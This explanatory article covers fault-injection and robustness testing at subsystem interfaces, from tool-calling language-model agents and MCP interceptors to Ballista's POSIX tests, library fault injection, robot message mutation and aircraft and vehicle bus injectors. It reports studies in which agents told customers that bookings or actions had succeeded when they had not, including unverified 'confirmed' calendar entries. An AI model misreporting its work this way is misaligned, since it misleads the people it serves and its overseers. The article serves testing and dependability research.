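# Fault injection and robustness testing at the interfaces between subsystems

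## What a fault-injection test consists of

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a system and observing what follows. Engineers use it because many of the conditions that worry them are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them to occur on a live system, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues observe in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). Early tools imitated hardware faults in processors and memory. Later tools applied the idea to distributed software and, recently, to programs built around language models. Much of this work takes place at interfaces, where one part of a system passes data, a request or a result to another.

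In one fault-injection test, a customer asks an agent to move an airline reservation to a different flight. The agent, a language model that acts in steps by calling outside programs and sending messages, calls the airline's booking tool. The tool returns `status: success`, but the stored reservation has not changed, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has been moved. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) created this situation with an injector that suppressed the update but left the tool's usual acknowledgement in place. It tested five model configurations on 30 such cases, and the agent relied on the false acknowledgement in 101 of 141 runs. The agent could have discovered the failure with one more call to look up the reservation.

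### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for such a case. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. If the agent is the system under test, the fault is the false acknowledgement from the tool. The error is the record of a flight change that never happened, held in the agent's working record of the conversation, and the failure is the message to the customer.

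An error does not always become a failure. The wrong part of the state may never affect the service, or something may overwrite it before it does. For example, an agent that looks up the reservation before replying finds the old flight still there and can correct its record. Avižienis and colleagues also hold that an outside fault does harm only if a weakness inside the system allows it. So when an injected fault does harm, the tester learns that the agent had no working check on what the tool returned.

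Which event counts as the fault depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. Suppose the booking tool's database had really dropped the update. Someone testing the tool would call the dropped update the fault and the false reply the failure, while someone testing the agent would call the false reply the fault. The failure of a component that provides a service is always an external fault for the component that receives it. The effects can also extend beyond the software, as when a passenger turns up for the wrong flight.

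Failures also differ in whether anything announces them. A tool that returns an error message has at least signalled its failure; the booking tool gave no signal. A run that ends wrongly although nothing indicated a problem when the fault occurred is a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues use that phrase more narrowly, for a component that stops sending anything at all, but writers on agents generally mean the quiet wrong result.)

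### Agents, tools and their protocols

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) defines an agent as something that, given a task description and the current state of its environment, produces a sequence of tool calls that leads to some final state. A tool call is a structured request with a name, such as `confirm_booking`, and a set of arguments. The model writes the request, the surrounding program executes it, and the reply is added to the text that the model reads before choosing its next step. That text is the model's only source of information about the booking.

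The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives applications a common interface to tools, replacing the separate connections developers once wrote for each pairing of application and tool. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes an application that acts as the host, contains the model and runs one client for each server it connects to. The servers offer the tools. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) states that these tools can call web services, query databases or execute system commands. A server may compile and start without errors but still fail to behave as the protocol requires once it is running, so build-time checks do not replace tests of the live exchange.

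Larger jobs often go to a team of agents. A controlling program or a lead agent divides the work into roles, and one agent's output becomes another's input. In the teams that Zhou and colleagues studied, a controller dispatches the task, agents request actions and receive the results, and the evidence passes to an agent that verifies it or decides. Agent-to-Agent messaging (A2A) is a protocol for such exchanges between agents that may run in separate processes or on separate machines. Much of what agents send each other is ordinary prose, so a message can lose a necessary fact and still be readable. Teams also share stored work, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists stale reads, conflicting writes and unclear ownership among the resulting problems.

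### Why testers inject at the boundary

A tester can intervene at each of these exchanges without inspecting or modifying the program on either side. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, presents MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tool servers. It acts as a server towards the agent and as a client towards the real server, so neither the agent nor the tool needs modification. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, selects a fault or none according to a seeded random schedule, forwards or alters the exchange, and writes a log entry. Runs through the injector with its faults switched off showed no statistically significant difference from runs without it. An interceptor could likewise inject the booking fault without access to the airline's code, by withholding the request and returning an acknowledgement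 in the usual form.

Many different causes can also produce the same effect at the boundary. A full disk, a bug in a transaction or an operator's mistake can each lose an update, and the agent may see the same false acknowledgement every time. Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects and sorted the failures in them into six forms visible at the interface: a slightly wrong result, a plausible but incorrect one, one of the wrong type or structure, an explicit error, a late reply, and no reply. This fits an argument by Arlat and Crouzet (2003), who held that to judge whether injected faults are realistic, it makes more sense to compare the errors they cause with real ones than to compare the faults themselves.

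Testing at the interface saves effort, but a wrong reply does not identify its cause. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network layers beneath their agents in 3,780 runs and found that one disturbance could produce several kinds of message fault, and that different disturbances could produce the same kind. The method also does not cover mistakes in the model's own reasoning, because they do not enter through the interface.

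### The four elements of a test

*Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) describes injecting physical faults into prototypes of fault-tolerant computers. Its scheme for describing a test applies to software agents with little change. The scheme has four sets: the faults injected (F), the activity that runs meanwhile (A), the readouts or observations recorded (R), and the measures computed from them (M). F and A are the test's inputs, and R and M are its outputs. The labels are those used in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993).

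For the booking test, the entry under F must specify which call to intercept, what to change and for how long; "false success" alone is not enough. He and colleagues identified the target request by reservation, flight changes, cabin and payment method, so that they could recognise a repeated attempt as the same request. Duration matters because an agent that notices the unchanged reservation can recover from a fault lasting one call by retrying, but cannot recover from a permanent fault that way.

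A, the activity, includes the customer's request, the starting contents of the reservation database, the model with its settings, and the simulated customer who converses with it. (*Robustness testing*, an overview, explains that dependability benchmarks call this the workload and the set of faults the faultload.) The activity determines whether the fault has any effect. If the customer asks only about baggage, the agent has no reason to call the update tool, and a fault placed there stays dormant. Such runs can badly distort a result. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs scheduled for faults received none, in at least 17 cases because the agent called no tool. Excluding those 55 raised the measured fall in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. An injected fault is therefore called an applied fault only if the trace shows that it reached its target. Counting only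 applied faults is right for measuring how an agent handles a fault, but the agent's choices then partly determine which runs count.

The choice of faults and activities also affects what the results represent. To limit bias, Arlat et al. recommended statistically sampling both from the conditions expected in service. He et al. had no record of service conditions to sample from. They listed 174 candidate cases for the booking fault from the benchmark's tasks and records, fixed their order before running any agent, and screened them in that order until 30 qualified.

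Under R, the transcript of the conversation is poor evidence of what happened, because the tool and the agent both reported success. The tester needs one record of what the database did and another of what reached the agent. In Sachin Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026), the program that executes tool calls logs whether each operation really ran, while the agent receives the reply with any injected fault applied. Gupta scores the steps the agent took as well as the end state. Of 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 left the files and records in the correct state but failed the full requirements, and 311 of those lacked source reads that the task required.

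An agent's own account is even weaker evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that never verified a flight booking but announced that the process was complete and created two real calendar entries marked "confirmed". The readouts for the booking test should therefore include the stored reservation before and after, the intercepted request, the altered reply, every later call and the message to the customer, recorded in the order they occurred. The order matters because an agent that looks up the reservation only after writing to the customer has already misinformed them.

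M is often a simple proportion. Coverage is the probability that a system handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has occurred. If a tester applies $n$ faults and the system handles $N(T)$ of them correctly within an observation time $T$, the estimate that Arlat and colleagues use is

$$\hat{C}(T) = \frac{N(T)}{n}.$$

If handling the booking fault correctly means never relying on the false acknowledgement, the results of He and colleagues give a coverage of 40/141, or about 28%. This average hides large differences between models. deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.6-terra relied on the acknowledgement in every run, while gpt-5.6-luna did so in one run of 29. Coverage is conditional on the fault, so estimating the overall failure rate also requires a separate estimate of how often real booking tools return false acknowledgements.

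A measure also needs a baseline, usually a matched clean run with the same task and settings but no fault, because agents report successes that didn't happen even when no fault is injected. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,797 ordinary airline runs, of which 393 failed. In 45% of the failures, the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not taken place. A tester who injected false acknowledgements and only counted false claims would therefore attribute to the fault some claims that would have occurred anyway. He et al. guarded against this by injecting the fault only where the same model configuration had first solved the clean version of the task. One clean success gives limited protection, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

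### What such tests look for

An ordinary requirements test supplies expected input and checks for the specified result, such as a changed reservation after a request to change a flight. Robustness testing examines whether a system behaves acceptably when its inputs or conditions are abnormal, and NASA's *Off Nominal Testing*, a guidance page for software engineers, treats fault injection as one form of it. Fuzzing is another form, in which a program generates random and often invalid input. The usual criterion is that the target neither crashes nor hangs, which the booking agent met. A fault-injection test uses a chosen fault, and detecting the booking agent's failure requires a statement of how it should have handled that fault. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system do harm, whereas Iannillo and colleagues, like most who inject faults, study ordinary breakdowns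 and exclude intelligent attackers.

NASA's guidance classifies the behaviour a test may reveal by whether the system functions and whether its requirements describe that behaviour.

| | In the requirements | Not in the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning | Good behaviour | Good surprise |
| Not functioning | Bug or defect | Bad surprise |

Everything outside the top left cell is off-nominal. If the airline's requirements oblige the agent to check the stored reservation before reporting a change, an agent that skips the check has a defect, and a tester could have written an ordinary test for it from the requirements. If the requirements never mention false acknowledgements, the wrong message to the customer is a bad surprise. NASA's own example is a crash caused by the lack of an error-handling routine that nobody had specified. Fault injection is most useful for finding bad surprises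 because, as NASA observes, project documents often describe abnormal conditions and the proper response to them vaguely or not at all. For the same reason, the test alone cannot settle what the agent should have done, so somebody has to decide that and write the requirement.

An agent that looks up the reservation unasked and catches the problem is a good surprise. NASA counts good surprises as a risk too, because developers may alter or remove a useful but undocumented behaviour. The booking case shows how easily that could happen. In a matched comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back. The agent then looked up the reservation in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false acknowledgement in all 115, up from 76.

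NASA describes a systematic procedure for finding unspecified behaviour, which starts from a model of the system's states and the permitted transitions between them. A tool adds to each state every transition that the model leaves out, then generates a test for each addition. If the system ignores the unexpected command, the tool records that as harmless; if the command wrongly changes the system's state, the test has found an off-nominal behaviour. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center applied related tests, which repeat an operation or its inverse, to messaging software from NASA's Goddard centre. They found that the software could deliver a single published message twice when two retrieval calls came close together.

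## Malformed values passed to software functions

The smallest interface at which a tester can inject a fault is a single function call. A program calls a function in another piece of software, such as the operating system, and supplies a fixed list of arguments. The function `read`, for example, takes a file descriptor (a number that identifies an open file), a buffer (an area of memory to receive the data) and a length. A faulty call might pass the descriptor of a closed file, a buffer that does not exist or a negative length. Ballista, a tool developed at Carnegie Mellon University, generates and runs such calls automatically.

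### The Ballista method

Ballista needs only a function's name and the data types of its parameters. It does not need the source code or a description of what the function should do, so it can test purchased software that comes with neither.

The tester first lists the data types that the interface accepts. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) tested 233 functions of POSIX, a standard interface for Unix-like operating systems, using only 20 data types. The tester defines test values for each type, not each function, and can therefore reuse the values written for the buffer in `read` for every other function that takes a buffer.

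Next, the tester attaches a pool of values to each type. For integers, the pool includes 0, 1, −1, the largest representable number and numbers next to powers of two. For pointers, which hold memory addresses, it includes NULL (an address that points to nothing), the address of memory the program has already released, and valid buffers of several sizes. Some values need preparation, such as a descriptor for a deleted file, which requires creating a file and then deleting it. Each value therefore comes with a short setup routine and a cleanup routine. One call can then test a situation that an ordinary program would reach only after a series of calls.

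The pools contain valid values as well as exceptional ones because one bad argument can hide the effect of another. On several operating systems, `write` returned normally whenever the length was zero, regardless of the other arguments. With a valid length and a NULL buffer, it crashed the calling program. A pool without a valid length would have missed that failure.

Ballista then forms every combination of the values. If parameter $i$ has $v_i$ test values, a function with $k$ parameters needs

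$$N = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_k$$

calls. Three parameters with 10, 10 and 12 values give 10 × 10 × 12 = 1,200 calls. For `read`, the pools held 13, 15 and 16 values, which made 3,120 calls. A fourth parameter with ten values would raise the 1,200 to 12,000, and at some point running everything takes too long. Kropp and colleagues set a limit of 5,000 calls per function, which only seven POSIX functions exceeded, and for those seven Ballista drew a pseudo-random sample of the combinations. When they compared samples with exhaustive runs, the failure rates differed by less than one percentage point. That is about what statistics would predict, since the standard error of a proportion estimated from 5,000 random draws is at most 0.7 points. Sampling is less reliable for finding rare failures. If only one of 12,000 combinations crashes the system, a sample of 5,000 has a 42% chance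 of including it.

Ballista runs each call in its own process, so a crash does not end the whole test, and it restores the system's state before the next call. In nearly every case that Kropp and colleagues checked, the failure recurred when they ran the call as a standalone program, which developers can use in a bug report.

Finally, Ballista classifies the result, using "doesn't crash, doesn't hang" as its only specification of acceptable behaviour. The operating system reports whether the process ended abnormally, and a timer detects hangs.

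### The CRASH scale and silent failures

The grades come from Koopman, Sung and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, who named the scale after their initials.

| Grade | Effect of the call |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The operating system crashes or hangs, or several tasks are affected |
| Restart | The calling task hangs, and someone has to kill and restart it |
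| Abort | The calling task ends abnormally, for example after a forbidden memory access |
| Silent | The call had invalid input but returns no error |
| Hindering | The call returns an error code that misdescribes the problem |

A tester can recognise the first three grades of failure without knowing what the function should have done. Silent failures are harder to recognise, because a call that returns success on bad input looks the same as one that returns success on good input. To detect them, the tester has to know whether the function should have returned an error for each combination of arguments.

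Koopman and colleagues looked for Silent failures by searching their logs for calls that reported success when they should have returned an error code, but they had to judge which of these to count. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer has made a mistake, but the hardware protects memory in whole pages and often cannot detect it. They thought it unreasonable to blame the operating system for such mistakes, so they counted only accesses to the addresses 0 and −1. They also left out cases such as a `write` of length zero, where the function may legitimately ignore its other arguments. Kropp and colleagues saw no practical way to make such judgements for 233 functions, and the 1998 version of Ballista did not detect Silent or Hindering failures. Some functions that it listed as free of failures may therefore have had them.

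For an ordinary workstation, the letters run from the most severe effect to the least. Designers of fault-tolerant systems may rank the effects differently, because they usually assume that a faulty component stops quickly and visibly. An Abort fits that assumption, but a Silent failure does not, because the software continues with a wrong result. When Koopman and colleagues compared five operating systems, only FTX, which ran on Stratus high-availability computers, had no Restart failures. But it did worse on Silent failures than QNX, which had many Aborts.

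### What the operating-system studies found

Kropp and colleagues ran Ballista on ten POSIX systems, making between 54,996 and 92,658 calls on each. Between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test. In Irix, HP-UX and LynxOS, one function could crash the entire system.

Functions with many parameters have far more tests than others, so a simple count of failed calls would mostly describe those functions. Kropp and colleagues instead calculated a failure rate for each function and averaged the rates. If function $i$ fails $f_i$ of its $n_i$ tests, the normalised rate over $m$ functions is

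$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f_i}{n_i}.$$

QNX failed about 31% of its 74,893 calls, but its normalised failure rate was 22.69%, the highest of the ten operating systems. AIX had the lowest, at 9.99%. These rates exclude Catastrophic failures, because a system crash tended to destroy the records.

*The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) extended the comparison to 15 systems. Depending on the system, 55% to 76% of the exceptional tests produced an error code, which a caller can act on, and another 18% to 33% ended in abnormal termination. The paper also reported tests that gave no indication of error, which made up roughly 6% to 19%. Single calls crashed five of the systems completely. The most common causes were illegal pointers, numeric overflows and attempts to read past the end of a file.

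*Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) covered 237 functions on six versions of Windows in more than two million tests, with similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could crash Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE, while Windows NT, Windows 2000 and Linux never crashed in the tests. Linux more often returned a usable error from system calls, but Windows NT and 2000 handled exceptional values in the C library better. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports that across the whole Ballista project, most of the 30 systems tested had failure rates above 10%, and 57 functions could crash an entire operating system with one invalid call.

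A failure rate gives every value in the pool equal weight, but real programs mostly pass valid ones, so a rate of 20% does not mean that one call in five fails in use. The rate also does not measure the number of bugs, since one missing check for NULL can fail hundreds of tests. Some failures are hardly defects. On Digital Unix, two functions that jump to an address supplied by the caller failed every test, but POSIX does not require them to survive a bad address.

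### Falsified return values

A function can also fail for reasons unrelated to its arguments, such as a lack of memory or a disk fault. The calling program then has to handle the error. Such errors seldom occur in a test laboratory, so the code that handles them rarely runs before release. *LFI* (Marinescu and Candea, 2009) describes a tool that reverses Ballista's approach by falsifying what a library returns and observing the calling program.

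LFI first finds which errors each library function can return by disassembling the compiled library and tracing which constants can reach the place where the function leaves its result. Many C functions return −1 and put the reason in a separate variable called `errno`, so LFI records that value too and later sets both. Marinescu and Candea preferred this analysis to the documentation because the documentation was sometimes wrong. The manual page for the Linux function `modify_ldt` listed three error codes, but LFI found a fourth, which the researchers confirmed by reading the code.

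The second step is to define a scenario, which pairs each fault with a condition for injecting it, such as "the fifth call to `readdir`". LFI then builds a substitute library with the same functions and has the system load it ahead of the real one. When the program calls a function, the substitute checks the condition and either returns the chosen error or passes the call to the real library.

Marinescu and Candea made 10% of the input and output calls in Pidgin, an instant-messaging program, fail at random. Pidgin crashed soon after they entered their login details. It uses a second process to look up internet addresses, and that process did not check whether its writes to the main program had completed. After an ordinary partial write, the main program read the wrong bytes as the size of an address, tried to reserve an enormous amount of memory and aborted.

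In *An Extensible Technique for High-Precision Testing of Recovery Code* (2010), Marinescu, Banabic and Candea added an analysis that searches a program for calls whose error returns are never checked, and injects faults there. They found 11 previously unknown bugs in four widely used or well-studied systems. One made the version-control program Git lose data after a failed attempt to set an environment variable. In the MySQL database, a failed `close` triggered clean-up code that released a lock a second time and crashed the server.

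Triggering the MySQL bug depended heavily on exactly when the fault was injected. Failing 10% of all `close` calls at random triggered it in 16 of 100 runs. Restricting the faults to calls from the right source file raised this to 45, and failing only those calls that closely followed the release of a lock triggered it every time. This kind of testing barely raises ordinary measures of test coverage. For Git, the injected faults exercised about 35% more of the recovery code, but coverage of the whole program rose only from 78.7% to 79.6%, because recovery code is a small part of it.

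### Which wrong values to inject

Ballista picks values by data type, but a tester could instead flip single bits of a correct value or replace it with a random one. In *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, Johansson, Suri and Murphy (2007) compared the three methods at the interface between Windows CE and its device drivers, the programs that operate particular hardware devices. They intercepted calls involving a serial-port driver, a network driver and a memory-card driver, changed one parameter at a time, and ran test applications to see what happened. The totals for the three drivers were as follows:

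| | Bit flips | Type-based values | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 5,742 | 946 | 3,495 |
| Running time (hours) | 76 | 10 | 40 |
| System crashes or hangs | 215 | 25 | 98 |
| Functions involved in them | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Across all injection methods, wrong values passed to 18 functions brought down the system. Bit flips exposed 17 of these functions, and random values exposed the remaining one. Johansson and colleagues explain the difference by how far the wrong value is from the right one. A random number in place of a memory address is usually so far off that even a basic check rejects it. Flipping one of the lowest bits often gives an address that is still valid but points to the wrong data, which can pass the check and do damage later. They therefore combined flips of the ten lowest bits and the highest bit with ten random values per parameter. This combination found the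 same vulnerable functions with 48.7% of the injections needed to run both methods in full.

The method also changed which driver ranked as most likely to spread errors to applications. It was the memory-card driver with bit flips and the serial driver with the other two methods. A robustness ranking of components is hard to interpret without knowing which values the testers injected.

To test whether real bugs produce such values, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues put small programming mistakes into three widely used libraries (*An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, 2014). They chose kinds of mistake that commonly survive testing in released software, ran each library with and without the mistake, and compared the data that reached the calling program. In 50% to 60% of the cases where the data differed, the mistake had corrupted much more than eight bytes, the size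 of one memory word on their machine, so a single bit flip imitates these errors poorly. In 75.2% of the cases with a wrong return value, other data in memory was wrong too, so a tool such as LFI, which changes only the return value and the accompanying error details, reproduces only part of the effect.

Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, repeated the exercise with 10,287 bugs in ten C and C++ programs. Among the runs in which a component passed on corrupted data or signalled an error, 45.8% had only corrupted data, 38.2% had only an error signal, and 16.0% had both. Tests that inject only error codes therefore miss the most common case, in which the caller receives corrupted data without warning.

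About 83% of the wrong values fitted a recognisable pattern, most often a small offset from the correct value or a special value such as 0, which Ballista's pools already contain. Natella and colleagues found few bit flips, but they classified any integer within 1,000 of the correct value as an offset before they considered whether it was a bit flip. Flipping one of the ten lowest bits of an integer changes it by at most 512, so such a flip would count as an offset. This helps reconcile their result with the success of bit flips in the Windows CE study, where the flips that worked best were mostly small offsets of the kind that programming mistakes often produce.

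### Values that would never occur

One objection is that no sensible program would pass many of these values, so a crash caused by one is the caller's fault. QNX's support staff told Koopman and colleagues that the company had treated such failures as bugs in the application, and the researchers conceded that this was true from a certain point of view.

They replied that real applications usually have bugs, so an operating system will eventually receive invalid input. Reuse makes this more likely because it exposes a component to callers that its developers did not foresee. Kropp and colleagues cited the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501, which reused navigation software from Ariane 4 under different flight conditions. They also argued against removing combinations that seem impossible, because a robustness test should find the interactions that programmers never considered.

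This is a good argument for injecting strange values to find weaknesses, but it does not justify using the results to predict how often a system will fail, which Kropp and colleagues said was not their aim. Lanzaro and colleagues make the same distinction. They say realism matters less when a tester wants to find inputs that cause failures, but is essential when the injected errors represent a faulty component in a dependability assessment.

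Marinescu, Banabic and Candea warn that developers can waste time debugging unrealistic faults, such as an error code injected into one kind of file access when the operating system returns it only for another. Fixing every failure can also hurt performance. Johansson and colleagues point out that operating systems commonly trust their drivers because checking every call would slow the system down. The researchers therefore call the crashes they caused vulnerabilities and leave open whether each one is a bug.

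### Robots and autonomous vehicles

Testing one call at a time works poorly for robot control software. Its components continuously exchange messages, build a model of the robot's surroundings, and correct the robot's movements using sensor readings. A single bad message sent to a component that has just started may have no effect, and an invented stream of messages would not change in response to the robot's movements.

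Hutchison and colleagues therefore let the system run and changed its messages in transit. Their tool, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), follows rules of the form "for all messages of this type on this channel between these two times, set this field to this value". The values come from a dictionary like Ballista's, and the rest of the message stays the same. On a ground vehicle, the injector altered messages on the internal network according to the data types of their fields (Koopman 2018, slides). The testers usually left timestamps and sequence numbers alone because receivers tended to reject the whole message if those values were bad, which hid more serious faults.

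A robot can also do harm without its software crashing, so the testers added monitors for safety rules, such as not moving while the emergency stop is engaged. Over five years they tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and land, sea and air vehicles, and analysed more than 150 of the bugs they found. About 69% of these showed up as crashes or hangs, but many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that did have them, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without a crash or hang.

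Several of the bugs were simple mistakes with numbers. One vehicle compared its speed with the speed limit without removing the minus sign, so the limit did not work in reverse. Another system brought large angles into the normal range by repeated subtraction. A large enough angle made the program loop forever, because floating-point numbers have limited precision and subtracting a small amount from a very large number can leave it unchanged. A third system compared its speed with a limit when the speed was NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Any ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so checking whether the speed is above the limit never reveals a violation.

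One wrong value in one field triggered 42% of the bugs, and one message with several wrong fields triggered another 22%. Only 8% needed repeated faulty data. Hutchison and colleagues infer that the triggering inputs lie close to normal operation and are therefore likely to occur in service, which partly answers the objection about impossible values. However, the rest of the message often had to be right. Some bugs appeared only when 10 to 14 fields met particular conditions, which a tester inventing messages from scratch would be unlikely to achieve. Of the 133 bugs that could be classified this way, 74 also needed normal messages before or after the fault, either to bring the system into the right state or to let the bad value take effect.

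The remedies were mostly simple too. Hutchison and colleagues judged that checks on individual values, such as rejecting NaN or enforcing a range, would have prevented 58 of the bugs. Checks that related values agree, for instance that an array's stated size matches its width and height, would have prevented another 40. Only 14 would have escaped both kinds of check.

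## Out-of-range and implausible signals in aircraft and vehicles

Many of the robot bugs that Hutchison and colleagues found came from a missing check on one value, or on two values that should agree. Aircraft and road vehicles depend heavily on such plausibility checks, which test whether a received value is possible, given its range, its rate of change or other signals. A control unit that receives an accelerator position of 140% can reject it immediately. A reading of 25% when the pedal is at 20% is harder to detect, because 25% is an ordinary value. Testers inject both kinds of signal to find out whether the checks detect them and whether the vehicle reaches a safe condition in time.

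### Getting between two control units

Aircraft and cars contain many small computers, called control units, that each handle a job such as braking and exchange messages over shared wiring called a bus. A tester can alter a message in transit by disconnecting one unit from the bus and connecting a device between the two. Sandia National Laboratories' *Bus repeater and bit injector for MIL-STD-1553/1760 communications bus* describes such a device for a bus found in commercial and military aircraft and in spacecraft. A bus controller directs the traffic on that bus, and units called remote terminals respond.

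Sandia's device receives the signals through a transceiver and passes them to a programmable logic chip that stores an ordered set of rules. If the incoming bits match a rule, the chip performs the action that the rule specifies, and the device sends the altered message on to the terminal or the controller. For example, a rule could select the messages that report the position of the pilot's control yoke and add two degrees to each reported position.

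The injector must also get false signals past the bus's own error checks. Each word on a MIL-STD-1553 bus ends with a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect a single flipped bit. If the injector changes the yoke position but leaves the old parity bit in place, the receiver may discard the word, and the false position never reaches the plausibility check. To test that check, the injector must recalculate the parity bit. Many messages in cars carry a checksum and a counter, which the injector must also set correctly.

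Fiaccola, Tronci and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Vehicle Fault Injection*, placed the injector inside a car's control unit instead. The unit computed an output and sent it over CAN, the most common vehicle bus, every 10 milliseconds. Their added code replaced the computed value with a fixed one just before transmission. To do this in a moving car without endangering the driver, they installed two identical units, a reference and one that received the faults. They also ran tests without the second unit to see whether a driver could keep control of the car.

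The testers traced the chain of data flows that could affect safety and injected faults only at the interfaces on that chain. In one project, this left five injection points and about 30 faults.

### The usual signal faults

Let $s(t)$ be the correct signal at time $t$, and suppose the fault begins at $t_0$. The table shows what the receiver gets and which check is most likely to detect the fault.

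| Fault | What the receiver gets | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | A value the sensor cannot produce, such as 140% | Range limit |
| Stuck | $s(t_0)$, whatever happens afterwards | Comparison with a second sensor |
| Offset | $s(t) + b$, with a constant error $b$ | Comparison with a second sensor |
| Slow drift | $s(t) + r(t - t_0)$, with an error that grows at rate $r$ | Comparison with a second sensor |
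| Noise | $s(t)$ plus a random error | Limit on the rate of change |
| Loss | No new value | Limit on the time since the last message |
| Delay | $s(t - d)$, a value that is $d$ too old | Timestamp |

The fault injector described in *Intelligent Fault Detection and Classification Based on Hybrid Deep Learning Methods* requires a fault type, a location, a time and, for most signal faults, a size. A stuck pedal signal has no effect while the driver keeps the pedal still, so the tester also has to choose a drive in which the pedal moves.

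### What the standards ask for

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Developers assign each piece of software a level, from A (the most critical) to E (which carries no objectives), according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, set out the standard's reasoning level by level. Even at Level D, developers must show that the finished program is robust with respect to its high-level requirements, which describe what the software has to do. From Level C upwards, they must also show this for the more detailed requirements from which programmers write the code.

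The evidence comes from robustness test cases, which include invalid input values, start-up under abnormal conditions, failures in incoming data, and attempts to force state changes that the requirements do not allow. DO-178C requires every robustness test to trace back to a requirement, but it does not prescribe a particular injector. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that some developers had read DO-178B as asking for extra tests beyond those based on requirements, and that DO-178C rules this out. He adds that developers who use defensive programming still need requirements that specify the correct response to abnormal inputs.

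ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades risks by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D demanding the most rigour. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the standard's tables mark each method for each level as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. Part 6, on software, recommends fault injection for unit testing at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. For integration testing, it highly recommends fault injection at ASIL C and D. Part 4 also includes fault injection among the test methods for the later stages, when engineers combine software with hardware, assemble the complete system and install it in a vehicle.

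Both standards remain in force in their established editions at the end of 2026. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists DO-178C, from 2011, as the current version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it in a circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report Rev 06.26.2025* (2025) mentions a possible revision of that circular.

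For road vehicles, the current edition of Part 6 is ISO (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024 and has marked for revision. The next edition is at the draft voting stage, and a 12-week ballot on Part 8 opened on 14 October (ISO, 2026).

### A timing example

ISO 26262 also provides the deadline for a fault-injection test, called the fault tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. Fiaccola and colleagues say their tests aim to verify that the safety mechanisms work within this interval.

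Suppose an accelerator pedal has two position sensors, and a control unit compares them every 10 ms. If the readings differ by more than 5 percentage points in five successive comparisons, the unit cuts engine power, which takes another 20 ms. Assume that a badly wrong pedal signal becomes dangerous after 100 ms. (These figures are invented.)

The tester makes one sensor jump from 20% to 60%. In the worst case the jump occurs just after a comparison, so the first mismatch follows almost 10 ms later and the fifth almost 50 ms after the fault. With $n$ required mismatches, a comparison interval $P$ and a reaction time $R$, the longest total is

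$$T_{\max} = nP + R = 5 \times 10 + 20 = 70 \text{ ms}.$$

The system meets the limit with 30 ms to spare. If the jump occurs just before a comparison, the total is only about 60 ms. A tester who always injects at the same point in the cycle could record 60 ms every time and miss the worst case. The 30 ms margin has to cover any delay that the sum leaves out. For instance, a reading that another unit sends every 10 ms on its own clock may already be nearly 10 ms old at the comparison.

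Now the tester adds an offset of 4.9 points to one sensor while the pedal is at 20%. The unit receives 24.9% and 20.0%. The difference is below the threshold, so the unit never counts a mismatch, however often it compares the sensors. If it uses the faulty sensor, the engine receives a demand 4.9 points too high for as long as the fault lasts. The check works as intended if an error of 4.9 points is harmless in that vehicle, but the threshold is too high if an error of 3 points can be dangerous.

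The same check can miss other faults or detect them late. A drift of half a point per second takes ten seconds to reach the threshold. An equal offset on both sensors, perhaps from a shared power supply, produces no difference between them. If a single matching comparison resets the counter, the check can miss even a 40-point error that disappears for one comparison in every five, so the signal could be wrong 80% of the time without causing a reaction.

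### Missed reactions and false reactions

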